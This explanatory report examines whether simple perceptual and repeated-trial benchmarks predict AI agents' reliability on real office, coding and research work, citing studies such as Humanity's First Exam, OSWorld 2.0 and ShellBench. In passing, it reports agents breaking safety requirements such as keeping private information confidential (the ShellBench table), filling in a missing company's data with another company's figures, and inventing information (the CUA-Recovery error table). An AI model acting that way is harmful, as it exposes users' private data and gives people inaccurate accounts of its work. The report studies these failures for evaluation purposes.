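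ClockBench tests whether models can read clocks with hands. When it launched in 2025, the best model scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked last. On VPCT, models predict which bucket a ball will land in after rolling down ramps. Three volunteers each solved all 100 problems, according to Epoch AI's *VPCT* page.

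Extra reasoning has not reliably helped on these tests. On the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. In BabyVision, the reasoning version of one large Qwen model scored 22.2% and the ordinary version 19.5%. Turning on reasoning may therefore fix many text failures but few visual ones.

Most of these models are no longer the latest, but GPT-6 Astra's low score on Humanity's Sixth Sense shows that the weakness persists.

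### What goes wrong when agents use screens

To find out whether such weaknesses cause failures at work, researchers have to separate misread screens from bad plans. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for systems that grade agents, defines a *perception error* as one in which the agent misreads the screen or misses something on it, such as an error message. In a *planning error*, the agent perceives the screen correctly but chooses a bad plan. In an *action error*, the plan and the target are right, but the agent carries out the step incorrectly, for example by clicking in the wrong place.

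*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs by six agents back to the first uncorrected mistake that caused the failure. The agents had worked on long tasks in several applications, such as email, calendars and online shops. Human annotators checked the labels.

| First uncorrected mistake | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missed or misread a visible detail | 5.8% |
| Aimed at the right target but clicked or typed elsewhere | 6.0% |
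| Misjudged the state of a page or program | 8.0% |
| Chose the wrong button or other control | 7.3% |
| Misjudged its own progress | 9.7% |
| Took an action that had no useful effect | 12.6% |
| Entered the wrong text or value | 5.8% |
| Planned badly or invented information | 21.2% |
| Stopped too early or ran out of steps | 23.5% |

Hu and colleagues attribute 36.1% of the failures to perception, but that category includes misjudged progress and actions that had no useful effect. The errors most like those on a perceptual test are missed or misread visible details. Together with misplaced clicks, which also involve judging position, they account for 11.8% of the failures. Perfect reading, counting and pointing would therefore have prevented only about one failure in eight, and fewer if the agents had then made other mistakes. The true share could be higher, because some cases in which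 agents misjudged a page or chose the wrong button may also have been visual errors.

One of these failures closely resembles an error on a perceptual test. A document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies. In another case, an agent mistook an idle command line for a busy one and waited 96 times in a row. The screen was easy to read, so this was more a failure of understanding than of vision.

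The shares may not apply to the leading agents, because three of the six agents were open models that completed at most 18% of the shorter source tasks even with three attempts each. Two of those three could act only through the graphical interface.

Other analyses give different shares because they use different tasks and categories. *Plover* (2026) examined a very small sample of 26 failures, of which 7 involved perception errors and 5 involved misdirected actions. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined 604 failures on tasks where agents had to find a website item from a description or a visual reference. When the agents used a computer in the ordinary way, 90.2% of the failures occurred because they didn't match the reference to a suitable item, which could be a problem with the image, the wording or the search.

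By contrast, nearly all the wrong answers on Humanity's Sixth Sense came from missed visual details. A perceptual test consists almost entirely of steps that depend on vision, while an office task also includes many that don't.

#### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and bank records. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6%. The researchers conclude that agents lost track of requirements, missed new messages and failed to check their work, but mostly had no trouble with basic control of the screen.

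The results for tasks that are easy for people fit this conclusion less well. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard. The researchers attribute the difficulty to visual and interactive demands, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen or checking an edited video. The percentages match one and four tasks out of nine, so this group may be very small.

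The pop-up failure also differs from those on perceptual tests. The agent correctly located the close button in a screenshot, but the button moved before the agent clicked. More accurate vision would not help unless the agent also reacted faster. A test with still images would not reveal this problem.

### Perceptual and applied scores for the same models

None of these studies reports both a score on a simple perceptual test and an error rate on real work for the same models. The closest ones compare perceptual scores with scores on broader tests.

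*ViCrit* (2025) reports the highest correlation. In its perceptual test, models check statements about an image against the image itself. Scores on this test correlated at 0.96 with average scores on eight other tests that combine images and text. This supports a version of claim (a), that models which fail more simple tests also do worse elsewhere, but *ViCrit* did not adjust for general capability. Models trained on the perceptual task also improved on questions about charts and mathematics. This result is more useful for claim (b), that the same cause produces both kinds of failure, although the training may have improved more than vision.

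Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a weaker connection between perceptual tests and chart reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but only 75.4% when counting how often two lines crossed. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven image tests that were more complex than BlindTest, but scored lower on BlindTest itself (50.2% against 58.5%). The researchers suggest that models can recognise a chart's overall trend without making out where its lines cross. A low BlindTest score may therefore matter little to a buyer who needs a summary of a sales chart, but it matters more to an engineer who needs the exact crossing point.

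A model can also do well on an image-based test without using the images. BabyVision cites an earlier finding that a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, with the images removed. *DatBench* (2026) found that how much images helped varied widely by type of task. Across its 26 models, scores on mathematics with images correlated at −0.19 with scores on spatial reasoning. The 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.21, so the negative correlation may be due to chance, but these results give no sign that models better at visual mathematics are also better at spatial reasoning.

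#### Document work

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives results for 45 models on 13 document tasks. Scores on pairs of tasks had an average correlation of 0.66, which fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for general ability, measured by the average score on the remaining tasks.

Even 0.09 may be too high an estimate of what the tasks share beyond general ability. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.66 only because of general ability, the same calculation would give about 0.08, because an average of eleven tasks is an imperfect measure of general ability.

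Pairs of tasks from the same family of skills were the exception and still correlated at 0.38. This is relevant to claim (d), that simple tests add information beyond general capability. A perceptual test will probably add little to a prediction about document work unless it closely resembles that work, for example by testing whether a model can match a ticked box to its label.

#### GPT and Claude

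No model took both BabyVision and OSWorld 2.0, but different versions from the same two companies did.

| Test | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 34.4% (GPT-5.2) | 14.2% (Opus 4.5) |
| OSWorld 2.0: partial credit on tasks needing visual or spatial precision | 51.2% (GPT-5.5) | 43.9% (Opus 4.7) |
| OSWorld 2.0: share of all tasks completed | 13.0% (GPT-5.5) | 18.2% (Opus 4.7) |

The GPT models did better on BabyVision, the perceptual test, and on the 45 office tasks that most needed vision, but the Claude model completed more tasks overall. Choosing between the companies by BabyVision score would therefore have meant picking the agent that finished fewer tasks. Two companies are too few to establish a correlation, but the pattern is consistent with Epoch AI's analysis, in which VPCT has a negative weight on the second component and tests of agents have positive weights.

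#### Gauges and medical images

The most specific prediction about work comes from *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*. It reports that models read a clock hand almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but often failed when the tip stopped short and they had to extend its line, and it predicts the same problem with pressure gauges, speedometers and compasses. The Decoder mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. That result is old, but reading clocks and reading gauges clearly require the same skill, and a company could test models on photographs of its own instruments.

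For medical images, the evidence is mainly a warning. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports that researchers who studied clock reading fear similar failures could have more serious consequences in medical scans and driving, but they did not measure failures in either area. A model may also give a wrong answer about a scan for reasons other than a visual error. MedGemma 1.5, for example, became less accurate when researchers added unrelated reports to the same images. To identify visual errors, researchers would need to ask the model to describe the scan before asking for a diagnosis, and compare its description with what a radiologist sees.

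### How agents avoid the weak skill

Much computer work that people do by eye is also possible through text. An agent can read a web page's code, open a spreadsheet with a short program, or use a command line instead of clicking. *TUA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use command lines, argues that graphical interfaces are natural for people but may not be the best choice for AI.

Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, a set of shorter computer tasks, need only a command line, and that an agent can do another 30% by using the command line and Python instead of the screen. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37% of its effort on these methods and 37% on the screen.

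Hu and colleagues argue that screenshot-based grading underestimates such agents because some produce few or no screenshots. On a test called MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 officially scored 45.1%, but 85.0% when the grader also read the agent's commands and their output. But this increase overstates the effect of the grading change, because the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

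Agents that work through text instead of the screen make fewer visual errors, but they may miss information that the program displays, which can cause other errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. The model also did less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

Models with weak perception can also do well on ordinary screens. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, using neither code nor the text description of the screen that some agents receive. Buttons and labels are usually large and well separated, like the shapes that models handled well in the easier versions of BlindTest. Precise selection is harder. In an example from *OpenCUA* (2025), an agent trying to turn the 2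 in "H2O" into a subscript often selected neighbouring characters as well.

### Where a perceptual failure is informative

A perceptual failure is most informative about work that requires the same skill and in which the necessary information is available only from the image. Examples include counting stock in a photograph, reading a gauge, following a pipe through an engineering drawing, and reading values from a chart without printed numbers. A model that cannot follow a line through a crossing on a test will probably have the same difficulty with a wiring diagram, whatever its score on a science exam.

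A perceptual score is weaker evidence for agents that operate ordinary software through screenshots. Vision matters at many steps, but most involve only clear text and buttons, and errors in planning and checking cause many of the failures. The score is more relevant if the work involves small controls or page layout, or if a misread number could lead to an irreversible action, such as the order for nine trophies.

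Perceptual failures are weak evidence about how reliably an agent will work on spreadsheets or digital text that it can open directly. They are even weaker evidence about a text-only coding task, because the model never uses its vision encoder. Coding that involves checking how a web page looks is an exception.

A company can measure how much vision matters in its own work by giving the same model the same task in two forms, such as a chart and the table of numbers behind it. If the model makes errors with the chart but not with the table, misreading the image is the likely cause. If it makes the same errors with both, better perception is unlikely to fix them.

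## Repeated trials and the rate of rare errors

A model that is right 97% of the time can do well on a benchmark and still be unfit for unattended work. If it handled 1,000 requests a day that were as hard for it as the test questions, it would get about 30 of them wrong. Claim (c) is that simple tests can reveal such errors if researchers repeat them. How useful this is to an employer depends partly on whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of request. A short trial will usually expose a model that regularly fails on one kind, but it will usually miss a model that fails occasionally on every kind.

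### Measuring one success and repeated success

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.97, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.9999%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 88.5%. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with thorough tests, while pass^k suits work that nobody checks.

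For a whole test, researchers calculate these figures for each task and then average them, so the result depends on how errors are distributed across tasks. For example, a test might consist of families of four variants and require a model to answer each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers per family. If the model always solves three variants and solves the fourth half the time, its average accuracy is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 87.5%, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Other models with the same average accuracy could have very different chances of getting all 16 right.

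| How the errors fall | Average accuracy | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| One variant in each family fails half the time | 87.5% | 6% |
| Every variant fails one time in eight | 87.5% | 12% |
| One family in eight always fails, and the others never do | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Pass^k therefore adds information beyond average accuracy only when models differ in how their errors cluster. If every model spread its errors evenly across tasks, pass^k would follow directly from pass@1. It would still magnify small differences in accuracy. A model with 97% accuracy would have a 61% chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row, compared with 85% for a model with 99% accuracy.

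Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, point out that pass@2 and pass^2 always sum to twice the average accuracy, because 1 − (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 2*p*. So if two models are equally accurate, the more consistent one must gain less from a second try.

#### How many attempts it takes

Researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If a model succeeds *c* times in *m* attempts, the standard unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the attempts. For five successes in six attempts and *k* = 4, this gives 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate, 5/6, to the fourth power gives 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

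Confirming a very low error rate takes many attempts. When a model makes no errors in *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 300 questions is thus compatible with an error rate of one in 100, and showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without an error. Asking 30 questions 100 times each would not be enough, because it would not test other kinds of question.

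### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, to measure repeated success. They sorted a pilot set of 500 questions into 23 narrow skills and wrote 321 new seed questions that each test one skill. The final exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four, and covers 20 of the skills.

According to Faisal, the three variants in each family change the wording, objects or layout of the seed question but keep its logic. Models answered each question six times without web search, code or special instructions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text only. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions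 private so that developers cannot train models on the answers.

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and variant. The weakest model scored 18.6% on this strict measure. On the lenient measure, which counts a family of variants as solved if the model succeeds at least once, the top five all scored 100%. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. All 18 models could therefore solve nearly every family at least once, and they differed mostly in how consistently they did so.

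#### Slips or regular failures?

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and completed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen evenly on all questions, it would have completed only 0.978^16, or about 70%, of families, so its errors must cluster in a few of them.

The wrong answers are strongly clustered. They make up 2.2% of all answers, and all of them fall in the 7.6% of cases where the model failed a family. In those cases, the model got about 2.2 / 7.6 = 29% of the answers wrong, or between four and five out of 16, which is closer to a regular weakness than to a rare slip.

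Clustering helps a company that uses a model for the same few tasks every day. A task that fails 29% of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten trial runs, whereas a task that fails 2.2% of the time has only a 20% chance. So the company can find the tasks that fail often and give them to someone else. A company with varied requests benefits less, because any new kind of request could be one the model regularly gets wrong.

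The scores are also less precise than they look. With 136 families, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way for a score of 92.4% and almost 7 points for a score of 80%.

#### Images and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions or paths account for 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects for 23%. Since 58% of the questions include an image, the 73% figure implies that models failed image questions about twice as often as text questions. The ratio would be higher if some of the remaining errors were reasoning errors on image questions.

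Extra reasoning improved results much less on images than on text and symbols, which fits other perceptual tests. The overall score is a poor guide for work that involves no images, because most of the errors behind it involve images.

#### Relevance to work

The top models did better than people on single attempts. At least three of four human raters had to answer a seed question correctly for it to be included, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% accuracy. To compare the consistency of people and models, researchers would also need people to answer every variant several times. The exam's results do not show that the leading models are less dependable than a person doing the same task.

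Kelly and colleagues required that at least one of five models fail each seed question. They also applied what they call "virality criteria", which included that the failure had to look absurd. None of these rules concerns how often such a question comes up at work or how much harm a wrong answer does, so the exam's error rates do not apply to ordinary requests.

The five models used to choose the seed questions date from May and June 2026 or earlier, and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the exam in the following six months. But a newer model might have a weakness that none of the five had, and this selection method would have excluded questions that expose it, so the exam is better for tracking known weaknesses than for finding new ones.

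Thirteen families look closer to office work than others do. They test whether a model follows strict instructions about format or about what to leave out, and a company that feeds a model's answers into other software depends on the model doing so. But a score of around 85% on 13 families would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way.

The study's three research questions are how low reliability falls on elementary tasks, how far it is below what models can do at their best, and where the gaps are concentrated. None of them is about a link between the exam and applied work. Kelly and colleagues reasonably argue that automated workflows need models that succeed every time, but a model could be consistent on the exam questions and inconsistent in a workflow, or the reverse.

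### Removing errors from the test itself

A model can be marked wrong on an easy test because the question is ambiguous or the official answer is wrong. Developers often assume that such faults explain the last 5% to 10% of errors on an old benchmark, so they move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) by creating *platinum benchmarks*, from which they removed as many of these faults as they could find.

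Researchers gave several leading models questions from 15 older benchmarks. They then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong official answers, and removed contradictory or unclear questions. One arithmetic problem, for example, began with ten stalls of cows and later referred to twenty.

| Benchmark | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share caused by faults in the test |
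|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about several passages) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic stories) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The assumption was nearly right for HotpotQA and badly wrong for Winograd. Even on the cleaned questions, almost every model made mistakes on almost every benchmark except the simplest arithmetic. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models, including o3-mini, did not recognize that "it" was the coffee.

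Some of these errors also followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time, so asking again would seldom help. As with GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on the exam, the average error rate can be low even when the error rate on a particular kind of question is high.

The platinum benchmarks come closer than Humanity's First Exam to measuring a general error rate on easy questions, because Vendrow and colleagues did not choose questions because models failed them. In January 2025 the average error rate, with five types of text task weighted equally, was 0.75% for OpenAI's o1 at high effort, 1.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.40% for GPT-4o and 6.88% for GPT-4o mini. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the current leaders probably make fewer errors. However, Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, and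 real requests are often ambiguous. The scores also don't measure how often a model fails the same question on repeated attempts.

More capable models tended to make fewer errors, but models differed in the kinds of questions they got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 21 of the 268 high-school mathematics questions wrong, while o3-mini at high effort got 2 wrong. On 164 questions about short passages, Claude made 3 errors and o3-mini made 35. A buyer who used the mathematics results to choose between them for reading documents would have picked the less reliable model.

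### Rewording the same request

Repeating a question word for word is a mild test of consistency, because customers and colleagues phrase the same request in different ways. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions on facts and mathematics without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models, the newest from 2025. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings.

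A follow-up experiment in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* separated the effect of wording from randomness. Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording mattered more than randomness in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Repeating the same wording therefore makes a model look more dependable than it will be for users who each phrase things their own way.

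#### How often accuracy picks the more consistent model

The full sample of more than twenty models ranked in a similar order by ordinary accuracy and by the share of questions solved under every wording. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the test, so the two rankings agreed on more than nine pairs in ten. A separate consistency test therefore adds little information for someone choosing between a weak model and a strong one.

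The choice is harder between models with similar accuracy. In 40 of 164 pairs within three points of each other, the more accurate model was less consistent, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of those 40. Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs with nearly equal average accuracy across all wordings. In 53% of them, one model did better when one success in five wordings was enough, and the other did better when all five had to succeed. Many of these reversals were small, and only 11 had a gap of more than two points under both criteria.

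One of the larger reversals occurred on BFCL, a test of whether models call software tools correctly. GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6 points ahead of Qwen3-1.7B when models had to succeed on all five wordings of a task, but 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. This lends some support to claim (d), that a test can add information beyond general capability, since the difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone. But the added information came from testing the same task repeatedly, and BFCL is not the kind of simple test discussed here.

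Changes to a model can also affect accuracy and consistency differently. Turning on the reasoning mode in Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions they answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. A company that updates a model or changes its settings could therefore miss a loss of consistency if it checks only the average score.

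#### Why strict scoring magnifies faults in the questions

Faulty questions do more damage when a model must answer every version correctly. People who checked a sample of the rewordings in the second study disagreed with the automatic check in 2% to 3% of cases. If 2.5% of rewordings change a question's meaning, a question with eight rewordings has an 18% chance of including at least one that does. On GSM8K and two other tests, the median model answered 20% to 24% of questions correctly under some wordings but not others, so faulty rewordings could account for a good part of that inconsistency.

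Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model received the same wordings. Faulty questions also cannot explain much of the result on Humanity's First Exam. A single wrong official answer would normally make a whole family impossible to complete, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 92.4% of families, so probably at most about 8% contain one.

### Consistency in agent tasks

A customer-service agent handles the same few kinds of request for thousands of people, so a company needs it to succeed nearly every time. Pass^k comes from tau-bench (2024), a test of customer-service agents in which the agent follows a written policy and a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated success on a broader set of everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a whole group or reconciling payments.

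One study used 100 tasks derived from more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task comes with a realistic collection of files (median 188), including outdated notices and sometimes phishing emails. Twelve models attempted the tasks in November 2026 through five *harnesses*, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. One model ran in only four. Each combination of model, harness and reasoning effort attempted every task three times, for 53,100 runs in all. A run passed only if it met every requirement.

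| Result | Average of all models and harnesses | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that pass (pass@1) | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| At least one of three attempts passes (pass@3) | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| All three attempts pass (pass^3) | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Some attempts pass and some fail | 33.0% | 26.3% |

*The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.*

Even Astra, the most accurate model on this test, completed only 48.8% of the tasks in all three attempts. That is still double the 24% expected of a model with the same 62.5% chance of passing each task, so Astra's successes clustered on certain tasks, as on Humanity's First Exam. When one of Astra's attempts passed, the other two also passed 78% of the time (48.8 / 62.5), compared with 64% for the average model. Astra was more consistent partly because more of the tasks are easy for it. These figures come from a single month,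 so they do not show whether consistency has risen as fast as accuracy.

Comparing overall scores from repeated runs would have revealed almost none of this variation. A typical configuration's overall score had a standard deviation of only two points between attempts, even though the outcome changed on about a third of tasks. Changes from success to failure nearly cancelled out changes from failure to success, much as they did when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions.

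#### How much of the inconsistency comes from grading

Part of the measured inconsistency comes from the grader. An AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks and agreed with human graders on individual requirements 89.9% of the time. In a separate check, Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work several times, and 6 of them received both a pass and a fail. An agent that did the same work three times could therefore get mixed results. The true pass^3 may be higher than 48.8%, but 40 items are too few for a reliable correction.

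Other failures were consistent and fairly minor. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name all the files that supported the choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts through the Codex harness and in one of nine through the OpenClaw harness. How reliably a model meets a requirement can therefore depend on the software around it. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left that software out of their exam.

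### Do the same models do well on both?

Two models have published scores on both Humanity's First Exam and ShellBench.

| Model | Exam: all repeats and variants correct | ShellBench: single attempts that pass | ShellBench: runs that break a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 58.7% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 61.9% | 12.2% |

Gemini 4 Carbon was more consistent on the simple questions, but Claude Fable 5.2 passed more agent tasks and violated fewer safety requirements, such as keeping private information confidential.

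Two models cannot establish a correlation, and the evidence for this reversal is weak. The exam scores differ by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance with 136 families. On ShellBench, the order depends on the harness. Claude led by 8.9 points in Claude Code, which Claude's developer makes, but the two were level in OpenClaw, and Gemini led by 3.7 points in Codex. The table also compares consistency on one test with performance on single attempts on the other.

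OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, since a version of Astra came first on both tests. But the exam tested GPT-6.2 Astra and ShellBench tested GPT-6 Astra, so this is evidence about a line of models rather than a single model.

Differences in content between the exam and ShellBench may matter more than any difference in consistency. Most errors on the exam are visual, whereas agents in ShellBench work through a command line, tool calls and direct connections to programs. A fairer comparison would use only the exam's 57 text families and match reasoning effort, because its effects vary by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points on ShellBench between its lowest and highest effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1.

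To test claim (c) properly, researchers could give the 12 ShellBench models the text families and measure repeated success on both tests. They would control for single-attempt accuracy, since better models will probably be more consistent on everything. With 12 models, however, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the link only if the partial correlation were about 0.76, much stronger than most of the adjusted correlations found between other tests.

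## Errors recorded in real and work-like use

Researchers can also collect failures from real or realistic work and examine what went wrong. Errors that resemble failures on simple tests support claim (b), that the two share a cause, although different causes can produce similar errors.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 classify errors in this way, but none sorted the errors by whether a simple test could have revealed them. The sorting below is therefore an interpretation of their categories. An error counts as similar to a simple-test failure if most people would see the right answer at once and a single short question could expose the same mistake.

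### Errors that a simple test could reveal

Some programming errors closely resemble failures on altered puzzles. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models 865 programming tasks and examined the 114 that all six failed. They found that models mistook the task for a different type of problem in 45 of these (39%). One task asked whether a string of square brackets contains one pair nested inside another. All six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, treated it as the standard exercise of checking whether brackets balance.

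Other failures in the same study came from flaws in the tasks. Many prompts left out details that the tests required, such as column names. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models on the other three benchmarks, failed the fewest tasks on the hardest benchmark, often because it took the instructions more literally. When a task asked for every address in a network, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped those that programmers usually leave out. This answer failed the test, but some users would have preferred it.

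Agents that work with files and databases make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three open models doing small office tasks. His counts add up to 276 failed runs. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses.

| Task | Runs per model | Granite 4 Small: failures | Llama 4 Maverick: failures | DeepSeek V3.1: failures |
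|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create files and folders | 60 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy lines from a text file | 60 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Analyse tables of customers and orders | 90 | 87 | 45 | 10 |
| Answer questions from a database | 90 | 53 | 30 | 26 |

Irrelevant information caused some of these failures, as it did in the car-wash and medical experiments. In one task, the agent had to find total revenue from a database that also contained tables it did not need. DeepSeek V3.1 failed 10 times out of 30, each time by multiplying the revenue by a product price from one of the unneeded tables. When a task involved orders above a certain amount, such as 24,734, models sometimes compared that number with the order's ID instead of its value. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12 of its 28 failures on one task.

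Models also carried on with requests they could not fulfil as written. When a company was missing from the database, DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes used the figures of a company with a similar name. This resembles the failures Wu and colleagues found with impossible requests. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 53% to 88% when it was instructed to inspect the database first and enter zero for missing companies, so a business that knows about such an error can often prevent it.

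Counting errors are harder to interpret. Granite failed to copy the right seven lines in six runs because it picked them out by reading through a long block of text. It also failed all 30 runs of a task that asked for the number of customers and their average age, because it estimated the answers instead of writing a short program. A person would probably miscount the lines too, but would know to use line numbers. A simple counting test can show that a model counts badly, but not whether it will choose to count with a tool.

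A model can make an elementary mistake and still complete the task. In 21 of the 22 runs in which Maverick completed the customer task, it first made an error, such as guessing the wrong column name, and then fixed it. Roig concludes that success depends more on recovering from errors than on avoiding them. This agrees with the weakest-step formula, in which a high repair rate can offset a high error rate, but three models are too few to establish a general rule. All three are also well behind the leading models of 2026, and Roig ran them without their reasoning modes.

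*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) grouped experts' reasons for preferring a professional's work to a model's on professional tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. A short test of instruction-following could reveal some of these errors, but the tasks in *GDPval* take a professional seven hours on average and can involve many files and requirements. A model that follows each instruction on its own may still overlook one among many.

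### Errors that a simple test would probably miss

#### Poor judgement of quality

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, floor plans and games. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. The best agent of October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some deliverables had several of these faults.

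Many of the faults are obvious to a person. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew a house that looked different from each angle. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when checking requires looking and listening. Simple questions can miss errors that people easily notice. For example, a model that delivers an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one could almost certainly say which length is longer.

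In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but both scores were clear rejections.

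One agent tried a few methods for detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. When these failed, it argued that no such method could work. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications instead of designing better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues relate this failure to models' tendency not to question the premise of a request, and give SimpleBench as the best illustration. The comparison with this simple test is suggestive but weak, because a model fails a trick question by overlooking something, whereas these agents had received the criticism many times. Wu and colleagues' finding that models often recognise a problem and then ignore it is a closer match. The researchers also disagree among themselves about the cause, with some blaming a lack of creativity and others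 a tendency to stick with an early idea.

The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Fable 5, which scores close to the human average on SimpleBench. If poor SimpleBench performance and failure to abandon a poor research design share a cause, these models should also be better at abandoning such designs. The evidence so far is too limited to settle the matter, because it comes from only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

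#### Losing track over hours or days

The research agents could follow simple rules at first, but later ignored them. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both exceeded a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected their papers without review. Both also finished with more than half of their budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the projects, spent the whole budget in just over two days.

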